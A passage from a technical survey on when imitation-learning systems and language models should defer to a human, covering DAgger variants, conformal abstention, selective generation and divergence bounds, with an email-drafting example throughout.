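| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

LazyDAgger used nine more human actions than SafeDAgger and 32 fewer switches. By Hoque and colleagues' reckoning, that saves the person time if each switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. SafeDAgger often handed back control before the person had finished the precise step that the robot couldn't do, and five of its trials ran out of actions. Both of LazyDAgger's failures, and three of SafeDAgger's, occurred because the robot didn't ask for help when it needed it, which longer takeovers can't fix.

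The two thresholds were equal in this experiment, so a gap between them can't explain the improvement. It came from comparing the robot's actions with the person's actual actions instead of relying on a prediction. That comparison is possible only while the person is in control, which is a reason to ask for segments. When a person takes over for several actions, the system can also use those actions to tell when she is no longer needed.

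Cohen and colleagues describe LazyDAgger as accepting more queries in total in return for fewer periods of querying. Their own imitator doesn't group its requests in this way. Fewer periods of querying don't always require more queries, however. *ThriftyDAgger*, a later paper by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), tested LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger on a new simulated task, threading a ring over a cylinder. During training, LazyDAgger needed an average of 13.2 human actions in each successful episode, compared with 19.8 for SafeDAgger. One possible explanation is that a robot that gets enough help the first time doesn't need to ask again.

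ThriftyDAgger also changes which situations prompt the robot to ask for help. The robot asks in unfamiliar situations, which the algorithm detects by training several copies of the policy and checking how much their actions differ. It also asks when a learned estimate of the probability of success is low. The second test is for bottlenecks, such as fitting the ring over the cylinder, where the robot has seen the situation many times but has little room for error. When Hoque and colleagues removed either test, the trained robot's success rate without help fell from 73% to 49%.

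The most useful evidence about people comes from a study in which ten participants each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. They were told to leave the game whenever a robot needed help. The table shows averages over sessions of 350 timesteps.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
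| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that SafeDAgger's frequent switches were the cause. This supports the claim that people work better with fewer, longer requests, but ThriftyDAgger also chose better moments to ask, so its results can't be attributed to length alone. LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger start takeovers in much the same way, so comparing them tests the claim better. LazyDAgger had half as many takeovers as SafeDAgger and its robots completed more tasks, but scores in the card game barely differed, given standard deviations of about 8.

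Longer takeovers don't always help either. When one person could assist the fully trained robots on the ring task, SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, LazyDAgger in 11 and ThriftyDAgger in all 20. ThriftyDAgger also used the most human actions in training, 43.6 per successful episode or roughly 50 per takeover, so some of its advantage may come from learning from more human behavior.

The hand-back rule would need adjusting for email. Suppose the representative takes over at "a discount of" and types "10". The next token is probably a percent sign, which the imitator would have predicted too, so LazyDAgger's rule could return control after one token. To get a whole sentence from her, the system would have to wait for several matching tokens in a row, or for a full stop.

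### Removing a claim or making it vaguer

A sentence can contain several claims. "We can offer you a 10% discount on the annual plan until Friday" includes the discount, the plan and the deadline, and the imitator may be unsure only about the deadline. One option is to abstain on that claim alone and send the rest.

Split conformal prediction, a statistical method, can attach a guarantee to the removal. Suppose the company has 99 old drafts in which someone has checked every claim, and the imitator has given each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. For each draft, the company records the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if every claim is true. Removing all claims that score at or below that number would leave only true ones. The company then sorts the 99 numbers and uses the 90th smallest as the cutoff for new drafts.

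If a new draft comes from the same source as the old ones, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cutoff, in which case every claim left in the draft is true. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the cutoff, so the system deletes more true claims along with the false ones. A system could even satisfy the guarantee by sending an empty email. The 90% is also an average over clients and possible sets of old drafts, and it no longer holds if clients start writing about something new.

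Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose making a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. In their method, selective abstraction, a language model writes a full answer, then splits it into short claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, and the model rewrites the selected claims as continuous text.

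To measure what this preserves, Goren and colleagues need a number for how much information a claim contains. They count how many things of the same kind the claim could be true of. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of all people and $\mathcal{E}_c$ for the people who fit claim $c$,

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39, "born in England" about 0.28, and "is a person" 0. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains, and risk is the share of remaining claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia. Averaging the risk over different levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

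Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Selective abstraction had a smaller area than removal for every model on both sets. The average improvement was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on the other questions, and the largest was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. They also let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without the ordered series of vaguer versions. Selective abstraction was only 7% to 8% better than this on average, so much of its advantage over removal seems to come from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them.

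Their method can also choose its threshold from checked examples, using a procedure based on split conformal prediction. The procedure aims to keep the share of false claims within a target limit, with a small allowance for error. It does not limit the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim. In repeated tests, the actual share was usually close to the target.

A vague claim can be true and still be unlike anything the imitated person would say, which these tests don't measure. If the representative always names the figure when she offers a discount, she wouldn't send "We can offer you a discount", even if it were true. The imitator could instead show her the doubtful claim and ask for the right number. She would have less to check than if it showed her a whole draft, and more context than if it asked for a single token. Goren and colleagues don't test this, because their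 system never asks anyone.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Selective abstraction needs a finished draft. If the imitator has misunderstood the client's email, everything after the first sentence may be wasted, and it would be better to stop early and pass the reply to the representative. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a rule for this. They assign a value $r_\perp$ between 0 and 1 to abstaining, which could represent the benefit of passing the question to a human or a better model. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. After each token, the system estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far $y_{1:t}$, and stops if

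$$V(x,y_{1:t})=P(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,y_{1:t})<r_\perp.$$

The estimate comes from a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input. To train it, Davidov and colleagues had the model write complete answers and checked each one. They labeled every token position in an answer with the result of that check, so a 200-token answer provides 200 training examples. For the sales office, the equivalent check would be asking the representative whether she would have sent each finished reply.

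Davidov and colleagues prove that if the estimate is perfect, this rule does at least as well on average as never abstaining, or as applying the same test once before writing begins. It can do worse than a single check partway through, because it can stop too early. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the answer currently has a 0.4 chance of being correct. The next token will change that chance to either 0 or 0.8, with equal probability. Under the rule, writing stops immediately, which is worth 0.5. Waiting for one more token and then deciding is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.65$. Their theorem subtracts a term for such recoveries, and they show that the rule does at least as well as a later check if poor answers never recover.

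In practice the rule did better than every alternative tested, including those that made the decision from the question alone and those that made it after a fixed number of tokens. The tests used two language models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on grade-school arithmetic problems and much harder competition problems. The table shows accuracy on the competition problems when each system abstained on 90% of them.

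| Model | No abstention | Best fixed check | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

These figures are for a system that rarely answers. Out of 100 competition problems, Phi-3-mini would answer ten and get about six right, compared with 16 right if it never abstained. That could still be a good arrangement if someone competent takes the other 90. On the arithmetic problems, both models were already right almost 90% of the time, and abstaining on 10% raised accuracy to 92%. The rule also worked outside mathematics. When Qwen2.5-7B continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text, stopping 30% of its responses left no toxic ones, while the best alternative had to stop 60% to do the same.

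Looking at part of the answer before deciding takes some computation. At 10% abstention, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. On average, it stopped in the first half of the answer.

Davidov and colleagues separate where the system decides whether to defer from how much work it hands over. The system can stop at any token, but it hands over the whole rest of the answer. The representative would receive a partial draft and could continue it or start again, and the experiments don't show which is better. If the draft already offers a 40% discount, she will want to delete that, so the system would frustrate her if it only let her continue from the stopping point.

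### Who decides where a segment ends

A segment has no natural boundaries, unlike a token, which is fixed once someone has chosen a vocabulary, or a whole reply, which ends when the email is sent. Designers can make a system look better or worse by moving the boundaries, as Rayan and Tewari's choice of grid shows. Segments also depend on each other. If the imitator deletes "We can offer you a 10% discount" but leaves "which brings the total to $900", the client gets an unexplained price that may also be wrong.

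Designers can answer the complaint about boundaries by setting them from data. ThriftyDAgger lets the person specify how often she is willing to be interrupted, then sets its thresholds so that past situations would have triggered requests at that rate. With a target of 1% of timesteps, unfamiliar situations triggered takeovers on 1.15% and risky ones on 0.79%. The target controls how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. Hoque and colleagues used a rule of thumb to end them, returning control to the robot only when the estimated risk is below its median and the robot's action is close enough to the person's.

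The exact thresholds may not matter much. In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues tried nine combinations of thresholds on each simulated task. The number of human actions and switches jumped only at the lowest starting threshold, and performance was fairly stable. But they had to rerun the experiment for every combination, and with a real person, each rerun would take some of the time the system is meant to save.

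Dependence between claims is harder to deal with. Goren and colleagues report that their method mostly preserves the connections between claims, and its last step lets the model repair the text. Making a claim vaguer should also do less damage than deleting it, because a later sentence about "the discount" still makes sense after "We can offer you a discount". But making the claim vaguer doesn't help with the $900 total, which depends on the exact discount. A system could treat the discount and the total as one claim, but it would have to identify in advance which claims depend on each other.

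Davidov and colleagues raise a related problem with an earlier method that divides a model's reasoning into chunks and judges the answer at the end of each one. The model may later correct a wrong intermediate answer or abandon a right one. They avoid this problem by predicting the final result from everything written so far. Letting the expert finish the sequence herself also prevents later text from relying on a claim she has changed, but she may have to rewrite several sentences that were fine.

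For business email, asking at sentence boundaries is probably good enough. The representative already writes in sentences, and she can see when the next one depends on the one she has just changed. The system could show her both sentences. It is still unclear whether this would save her time compared with token requests or whole drafts, because the text experiments involved no people, and the experiments that did were on robots.

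## The case for accepting or refusing a whole answer or episode

The main reason to accept or refuse a whole reply is that some mistakes can only be checked for in the finished text. The imitator writes a complete draft, and the system either sends it or refuses to. If an email offers a 10% discount and later gives a total of $900, a reviewer can't tell whether the total is right from that sentence alone. A single sentence also isn't enough to judge whether the reply answers the client's question or contradicts itself.

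A whole reply is also easier to judge than a token. The sales representative could answer the same client in hundreds of acceptable ways, so she learns very little from a word that differs from the one she would have picked. With a finished draft, she only has to read it and decide whether she would be happy to send it.

### How selective generation works

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that limits how often the released answers are wrong. A language model, the generator $G$, reads a question $x$ and writes an answer $G(x)$. A selection function then takes the question and the finished answer and returns 1 if the system should give the answer, or 0 if it should say "I don't know". In the simplest version, it returns 1 whenever a confidence score for the answer reaches a threshold.

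The method limits the false discovery rate,

$$\text{FDR}=P\bigl(G(x)\text{ is wrong}\mid\text{the system gives }G(x)\bigr).$$

A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong has a false discovery rate of 50%, even though only 5% of the people who asked received a wrong answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a related method, conformal abstention, limits the second of these rates. A system can lower that rate just by answering fewer questions, so a low rate gives little assurance to a client who does get a reply.

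Someone has to decide which answers are wrong. In classification, researchers usually check whether the answer exactly matches a reference, but this test can reject a correct answer. One of Lee, Kim and colleagues' test questions asks who plays Draco Malfoy. The reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton" and the model answered "Tom Felton", so an exact-match test marks the model wrong.

Lee, Kim and colleagues use entailment instead. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An answer counts as right if it entails the reference answer, whatever words it uses. An answer that adds a falsehood to the right fact therefore still passes. They also apply the test loosely. For a film with a reference release date of December 25, 2008, they accept "released in 2008", although the year doesn't entail the day. In the sales office, entailment would test whether a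 draft has the content of the representative's own reply, but not whether it sounds like her.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a sample of questions for which people have marked the generator's answers. For any threshold, the company can count how many of these answers the system would have released and how many of those were wrong. The number of wrong answers might be low by luck, so the method uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence limit on the true rate. Suppose the company fixes a threshold in advance and 100 calibration answers pass it. If 15 or fewer are wrong, the company can be 98% confident that the false discovery rate is at most 25%. A limit of 5% would require at least 77 passing answers, even if none were wrong. The real requirements are somewhat stricter, because the method tests several thresholds and divides the 2% risk of a mistake among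 them.

If some threshold meets the target rate $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(\text{FDR}\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading calibration set. The split conformal guarantee for claims averages over calibration sets, whereas this one holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of them. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest limit it can support. The guarantee assumes that new questions come independently from the same source as the old ones.

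Human verdicts are expensive, so Lee, Kim and colleagues also use a second model to judge entailment for unmarked answers. They use the human verdicts to limit how often this model wrongly approves an answer, and add that limit to the error rate. The table shows this version's results with $\delta=0.02$. People had marked 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. A fifth of these answers served as the test set.

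| Model | Questions | Target error rate | Achieved | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Natural Questions | 25% | 15.9% | 73.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Natural Questions | 25% | 6.9% | 31.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | SQuAD | 15% | 9.2% | 85.0% |

The achieved rates are well below the targets, especially for Alpaca-7B, so the system refused answers it could have given. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a tighter limit would help. Even so, the GPT-3.5-Turbo system answers about 73 of every 100 Natural Questions and gets about 12 of those wrong, which would be far too many for a sales office.

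How correctness was tested made a large difference. Lee, Kim and colleagues split the GPT-3.5-Turbo data at random 100 times. The method found a threshold that met the target in every split when it used human entailment verdicts, but in none when it used exact match. Terven and colleagues had a person review ChatGPT's proposed verdicts on 62 answers that exact match had marked wrong, and 40 of those answers turned out to be right. They didn't choose the 62 at random, so exact match may be more reliable overall than this suggests.

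### From token probabilities to one score

The guarantee holds with any confidence score, but a poor score makes the system refuse too much. When Lee, Kim and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers by their probability alone, the second version of the method couldn't meet the 25% target, and the system answered only 28% of questions at the best threshold the method found. They also tried a self-consistency score, which measures how well an answer agrees with several others sampled for the same question. With that score, the method met the target and the system answered 78% of questions.

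One problem with judging a whole answer by its probability is that the probability falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a 20-token answer has probability 0.36 and a 200-token answer has probability 0.000035. With a threshold between those two values, the long answer is refused even though its tokens are each as probable as those in the short one.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, compared ways to combine token probabilities into one score, for cascades that hand over whole questions instead of single tokens. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the small model gave to the $i$-th of its $n$ tokens. The two obvious scores are

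$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

In French-to-English translation, the sum deferred too many long outputs. The small model's longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase, so length was some evidence of a problem, but the sum gave it too much weight. The average deferred too many short outputs, because the small model's confidence was usually lowest on its early tokens and a short output has few later ones to raise the average.

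An average can also hide a doubtful token that matters. Take a 200-token email in which 199 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, the size of the discount, has probability 0.05. The geometric mean of these probabilities is about 0.975. An email whose tokens all have probability 0.97 scores lower, although none of its tokens is nearly as doubtful as the discount.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried quantiles, sorting an answer's token probabilities and using the value at a fixed position, such as the lowest, or the one that 80% of tokens fall below. The lowest value identified repetition and unknown characters well, while the 80% value mostly picked out short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile worked well on every task, so they trained a small network that takes several quantiles, the sum and the average as input. For questions with definite answers, they trained it to predict whether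 the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. The table shows how much each score improved on random deferral, measured by the area under a curve of output quality against the share of questions deferred.

| Score | Logical inference (MNLI) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | German to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.6% | −13.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | −0.3% | +3.6% | +0.5% |
| Lowest token | −2.0% | −13.1% | +0.3% |
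| 80% quantile | +7.3% | +2.4% | +2.8% |
| Trained network | +10.4% | +15.5% | +3.6% |

The network wasn't always best. On a set of Swahili questions, it improved on random deferral by 5.2%, while the plain sum improved on it by 9.7%. On the trivia questions, the network's result rose to 19.6% when the network also received internal information from both models, but a human expert can't supply comparable information without reading the question.

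Refusing answers with low probability scores can also make a person's common phrasings too frequent. Suppose the representative opens 70% of her emails with "Thanks" and 30% with "Good", and the imitator matches her exactly. If the threshold refuses every draft with the rarer opening and she rewrites those herself, she will start 70% of them with "Thanks", so clients will see it in 91% of emails. Self-consistency compares what the drafts claim, so it avoids this problem if the entailment model ignores greetings.

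### Asking the model whether its answer is right

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, replaced the sequence score with the probability of a single token. Earlier research had found that language models' probabilities are fairly reliable when the models answer multiple-choice questions or judge a statement true or false. So Ren and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it a question about that answer.

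In one version, the model chooses the best of four sampled answers, each labeled with a letter. It may favor a letter because of its position, but shuffling the answers and averaging the results can correct this. All four answers may also be wrong, so the choices include "None of the above". In another version, the model sees one answer and judges whether it is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. A hybrid picks an answer with the multiple-choice question and scores it with the yes-or-no question, subtracting the probability of "None of the above" where possible.

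They tested these scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The table shows the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Score | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Average over tokens | 50.1% | 42.1% |
| Yes-or-no question | 73.8% | 48.5% |
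| Hybrid | 75.3% | 51.7% |

The more probable answers were more often wrong, perhaps because a popular misconception is also a likely string of words. Self-evaluation helped PaLM-2 a lot but left GPT-3 close to chance, so a designer can't assume that a model will evaluate its own answers well. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023) describes a way to train the self-evaluation prompt instead of writing it by hand. The model reuses the state it saved while writing the answer, which reduces the computation needed for the extra question.

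Ren and colleagues also used programs to mark the answers. The program for TruthfulQA matched people's judgments 90% to 95% of the time, but the one for summaries of Reddit posts predicted people's ratings with only 71% accuracy. Judging whether the representative would send an email is probably more like rating a summary than checking a fact, so the sales office would need more of her own verdicts.

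### Newer results on learning when to abstain

The results above all date from 2023 and 2024, and the models are now old. Terven and colleagues started from the yes-or-no question and asked what training could add. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and a scoring rule with a threshold $\tau$. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining earns nothing. This is equivalent to valuing abstention at $\tau$ in Davidov and colleagues' stopping rule, so the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above $\tau$.

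One approach kept the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The baseline used the original model's yes-or-no score, adjusted to match how often it was right on 500 other questions. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. At the 0.85 threshold, the baseline answered two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21% and got 11% of those wrong.

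The selector transferred poorly to NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where 43% of the answers it released were wrong and it scored lower than a system that always abstains. Correcting some of the exact-match errors brought its score closer to zero but not reliably above it.

The other approach used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, to teach Qwen3-14B to say "I don't know" itself. The best of four versions scored 0.009 per TriviaQA question, compared with 0.024 for the baseline and 0.042 for the selector. The ranking of the versions changed between training runs. Terven and colleagues give a possible reason. The training compares several responses to the same question, and if the model answers every time, a higher penalty for guessing lowers all the rewards equally, so the model doesn't learn to abstain. With only three runs per version and a small training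 budget, this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. However, the selector also took far fewer resources to train.

Both the selector and Lee, Kim and colleagues' method learn from a fixed set of old answers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the assumption that new questions resemble the old ones. Its system chooses a threshold for each question, then answers or abstains. If it answers, the only feedback it gets is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The questions can come from an adversary who has seen all the system's past decisions but not the current one.

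The system keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and draws a threshold at random for each question, favoring those with more weight. A thumbs-down on an answer with a score of 0.7 counts against every threshold up to 0.7, because all of them would have released it. Lee, Jung and Park prove that, unless the system ends up almost always abstaining, the error rate among its answers exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ questions.

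That limit is loose for a small office. With 1,000 thresholds and 98% confidence, the formula puts the error rate after 30,000 questions at no more than 8 percentage points above the target if the system answers nearly everything, or 15 points if it answers half. After the sales office's 1,000 emails, the margin would be at least 44 points, too wide to be useful. The actual results were better than this limit. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, the error rate among answers fell to about 11% over 15,000 questions, against a target of 10%, compared with about 19% without abstention. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, provided the feedback.

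The guarantee covers the whole stream of questions, not each part of it. When Lee, Jung and Park mixed easy trivia with the harder Natural Questions, the system got 5% to 7% of its trivia answers wrong and 16% to 21% of its Natural Questions answers wrong. The answers were marked by GPT-5.4-nano, which had agreed with people on 92% of a sample from Natural Questions. With GPT-5.4, a steady mix and a target of 10%, the overall error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions were hard and 13.8% when four-fifths were. A sales office could likewise meet its overall target while sending many bad replies to clients with unusual requests. It would also learn about each bad reply only after the client had read it.

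### Refusing an episode before it starts

All of these methods can evaluate the answer before anyone acts on it. A fabric-folding robot produces no draft before it acts, so a system that accepts or refuses whole episodes has to decide from the starting state. None of these papers tests such a system, so the rest of the argument relies on their definitions and simple probability.

Suppose the imitator is about to negotiate over several emails, and 80% of the negotiations that start like this one end well. A perfect judge who could read each finished negotiation in advance would accept the good ones and refuse the rest. At the first email, however, they all look alike, so the system can only estimate the average chance of success over all the ways the episode could go. Each negotiation then has a 20% chance of going wrong, and a system with a target error rate of 5% has to refuse them all and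 leave the work to the representative. Some systems already choose between language models from the prompt alone, as Gupta and colleagues note, but the chosen model's answer is still a draft that someone can reject.

The same guarantee is available for whole episodes, because the company can still score starting states, run a sample of episodes to the end and set a threshold. But a bad calibration episode can lose a client or damage a robot, unlike a bad draft, which the company can leave unsent. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 with 98% confidence, the company would need about 3,900 accepted episodes with no failures. Records of the representative's own negotiations can't replace these episodes, because they don't show how the imitator would have done. In the setting that Cohen and colleagues study, nothing ever resets, so there is only one episode. The company would have no calibration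 set and could decide only whether to start.

Rehearsal in simulation can restore some of the ability to refuse an episode before it has real effects. If the simulator is exact and the environment has no randomness, the system can run the episode in simulation, show the result to a judge and, if the judge accepts it, repeat the same actions for real. A script that reorganizes files comes close to this case, since the system can run it on a copy of the disk first.

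If the environment is random, a rehearsal shows only one way the episode could go. Many rehearsals would give a good estimate of the 80% in the negotiation example, but they wouldn't show whether this negotiation will be one of the failures. Rehearsals are most useful when starting states differ in risk and the system can't identify the riskier ones. If a hundred rehearsals from one state produced no failures, we could say with 98% confidence that the chance of failure from that state is below about 4%.

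That limit applies to the simulator. If it misplaces up to 0.1% of the probability at each step, the real chance of failure over 200 steps could be as much as 18 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A simulated client would probably be much less accurate than that, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a good one. The office can still check each reply before it goes out. But it would then be judging replies one at a time, and a series of replies that each look acceptable can end in a discount that the representative would never have agreed to.

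## How the unit changes what counts as an error

An imitator can get nearly every token right and still send many bad emails. Suppose it writes all 1,000 replies for the sales representative, a total of 200,000 tokens, and gets 200 tokens (0.1%) wrong. If one wrong token is enough to spoil a reply, the number of clients who get a bad email could be anywhere from one, if all the errors are in the same reply, to 200, if each is in a different reply.

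With a token error rate of $\varepsilon$ and replies of $H$ tokens, the share of replies that contain an error can be anywhere from $\varepsilon$ to $H\varepsilon$. For 200-token emails and a token error rate of 0.1%, that range is 0.1% to 20%. If errors were independent across tokens, about 18% of emails would contain at least one, since $1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18$. Errors probably cluster more than that, because a wrong discount makes the sentences that explain it wrong too. But a designer who knows only the token error rate can't tell where in that range the share of clients who get a bad email will fall.

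Counting wrong tokens also assumes that someone can recognize them. If the imitator opens half of its emails with "Thanks" and half with "Good", just as the representative does, its opening will differ from hers half of the time. With ten such choices in an email, it would match her whole reply about once in 1,000 attempts. Foster and colleagues run into this problem when they define the distance between two policies as the chance that their actions differ anywhere in an episode, because a person who varies her wording then has a nonzero distance from herself.

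We could instead call a token wrong only if she would never write it. But then an imitator that always offered the largest discount she ever gives would make no errors. To catch that, we have to compare how often she and the imitator offer each discount.

### Distances between two writers

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of what the representative writes and $Q$ the distribution of what the imitator writes, where $x$ can be a token, a sentence or a whole reply. One distance between them is total variation, the $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ in the deferral rule for speculative cascades. The theory also uses two others:

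$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If it is 0.1 for whole replies, and the representative offers more than 30% off in 2% of her emails, the imitator does so in at most 12%. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) equivalently describes total variation as the largest amount by which the representative's average score can exceed the imitator's, under any rule that scores each reply between 0 and 1.

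The squared Hellinger distance, $D_{\mathrm H}^2$, is useful mainly because it fits the mathematics of learning from data. It ranges from 0 to 2, and total variation is at most its square root.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more probable the representative's own text is under $P$ than under $Q$, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something she does write. It also depends on which distribution comes first. For models A and B in the discount example, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.26 in either order, while the KL divergence is 0.50 with A first and 0.58 with B first.

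KL divergence has one property that makes it convenient for long texts, which is that it adds up exactly. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, write the rule as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim P}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s_h)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $s_h$ is the text before token $h$, and the average is over text that the representative writes. Total variation doesn't add up like this. The token distances give only an upper limit for the reply, and it can be a very poor one.

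Suppose the KL divergence is 0.0001 at each token, so that it is 0.02 for a 200-token reply. Pinsker's inequality converts this to total variation:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

A designer can apply the inequality to each token, each sentence or the whole reply, and then add up the results.

| Unit | KL per unit | Limit on total variation per unit | Sum over the reply |
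|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 1.41 |
| Sentence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| Whole reply | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three rows describe the same imitator, but the token calculation is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Adding up the token distances allows for the worst case, in which every small difference points the same way. The differences actually partly cancel, because some tokens look slightly more like the representative and others slightly more like the imitator.

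The same calculation gives no useful limit for all 1,000 emails together. If the emails are independent, their KL divergence is 20, and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit above 3. A tighter inequality would not help much, because if every email differs slightly from what she would write, someone who knew both distributions could read all 1,000 and identify the writer with better than 99% accuracy. A client who sees only one email could do little better than guess.

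### How errors compound

The chain rule averages over text the representative wrote, but the imitator has to continue its own text. Once it has offered a 40% discount that she would never have offered, her old emails don't show what to write next. It may then make more errors that take it even further from what she would write, which is known as the compounding-error problem.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. Suppose the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of an episode of length $T$, when the earlier steps are the demonstrator's. Its first error comes at step $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore at most

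$$\sum_{h=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-h+1)=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon.$$

A 200-token reply with an error rate of 0.1% per token would contain, on average, 0.2 wrong tokens if errors never spread and up to 20 if they always did.

The quadratic growth appears only when each wrong token counts separately. If the client accepts or rejects the whole email, the first error spoils it and later errors can't make it worse, so the chance of a spoiled reply is at most $T\varepsilon$, or 20%.

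Ross and Bagnell also showed that a learner can reduce $T^2\varepsilon$ to $T\varepsilon$ if it gets labels in situations it has reached itself and the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes. Foster and colleagues measure recovery by the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A mistaken 40% discount causes little loss in a draft, but could lose the profit on the whole sale once the client has accepted it.

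Robotics researchers also use compounding errors to argue for larger units. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a robot carrying out several actions per decision makes fewer decisions in each episode, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The drawback is that the robot doesn't look at its surroundings during those actions.

### Learning whole replies at once

Foster and colleagues argue that compounding errors are less of a problem than the $T^2\varepsilon$ limit suggests. They study an imitator that trains on $n$ complete episodes by minimizing log loss, the sum of $-\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$ over all tokens. This is how developers normally train language models to predict text. Because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, minimizing the sum also finds the candidate model under which the complete replies are most probable. Write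 $|\Pi|$ for the number of candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over whole episodes. The horizon doesn't appear in this limit.

The proof is easiest to follow for a demonstrator who always answers a given email the same way. When the representative and the imitator answer the same email, their text is identical up to the first difference, so until then it doesn't matter which of them is writing. The chance that they ever differ is therefore the same whether it is measured on her text or on the imitator's. Her old emails are enough to estimate that chance, and nothing after the first difference affects it.

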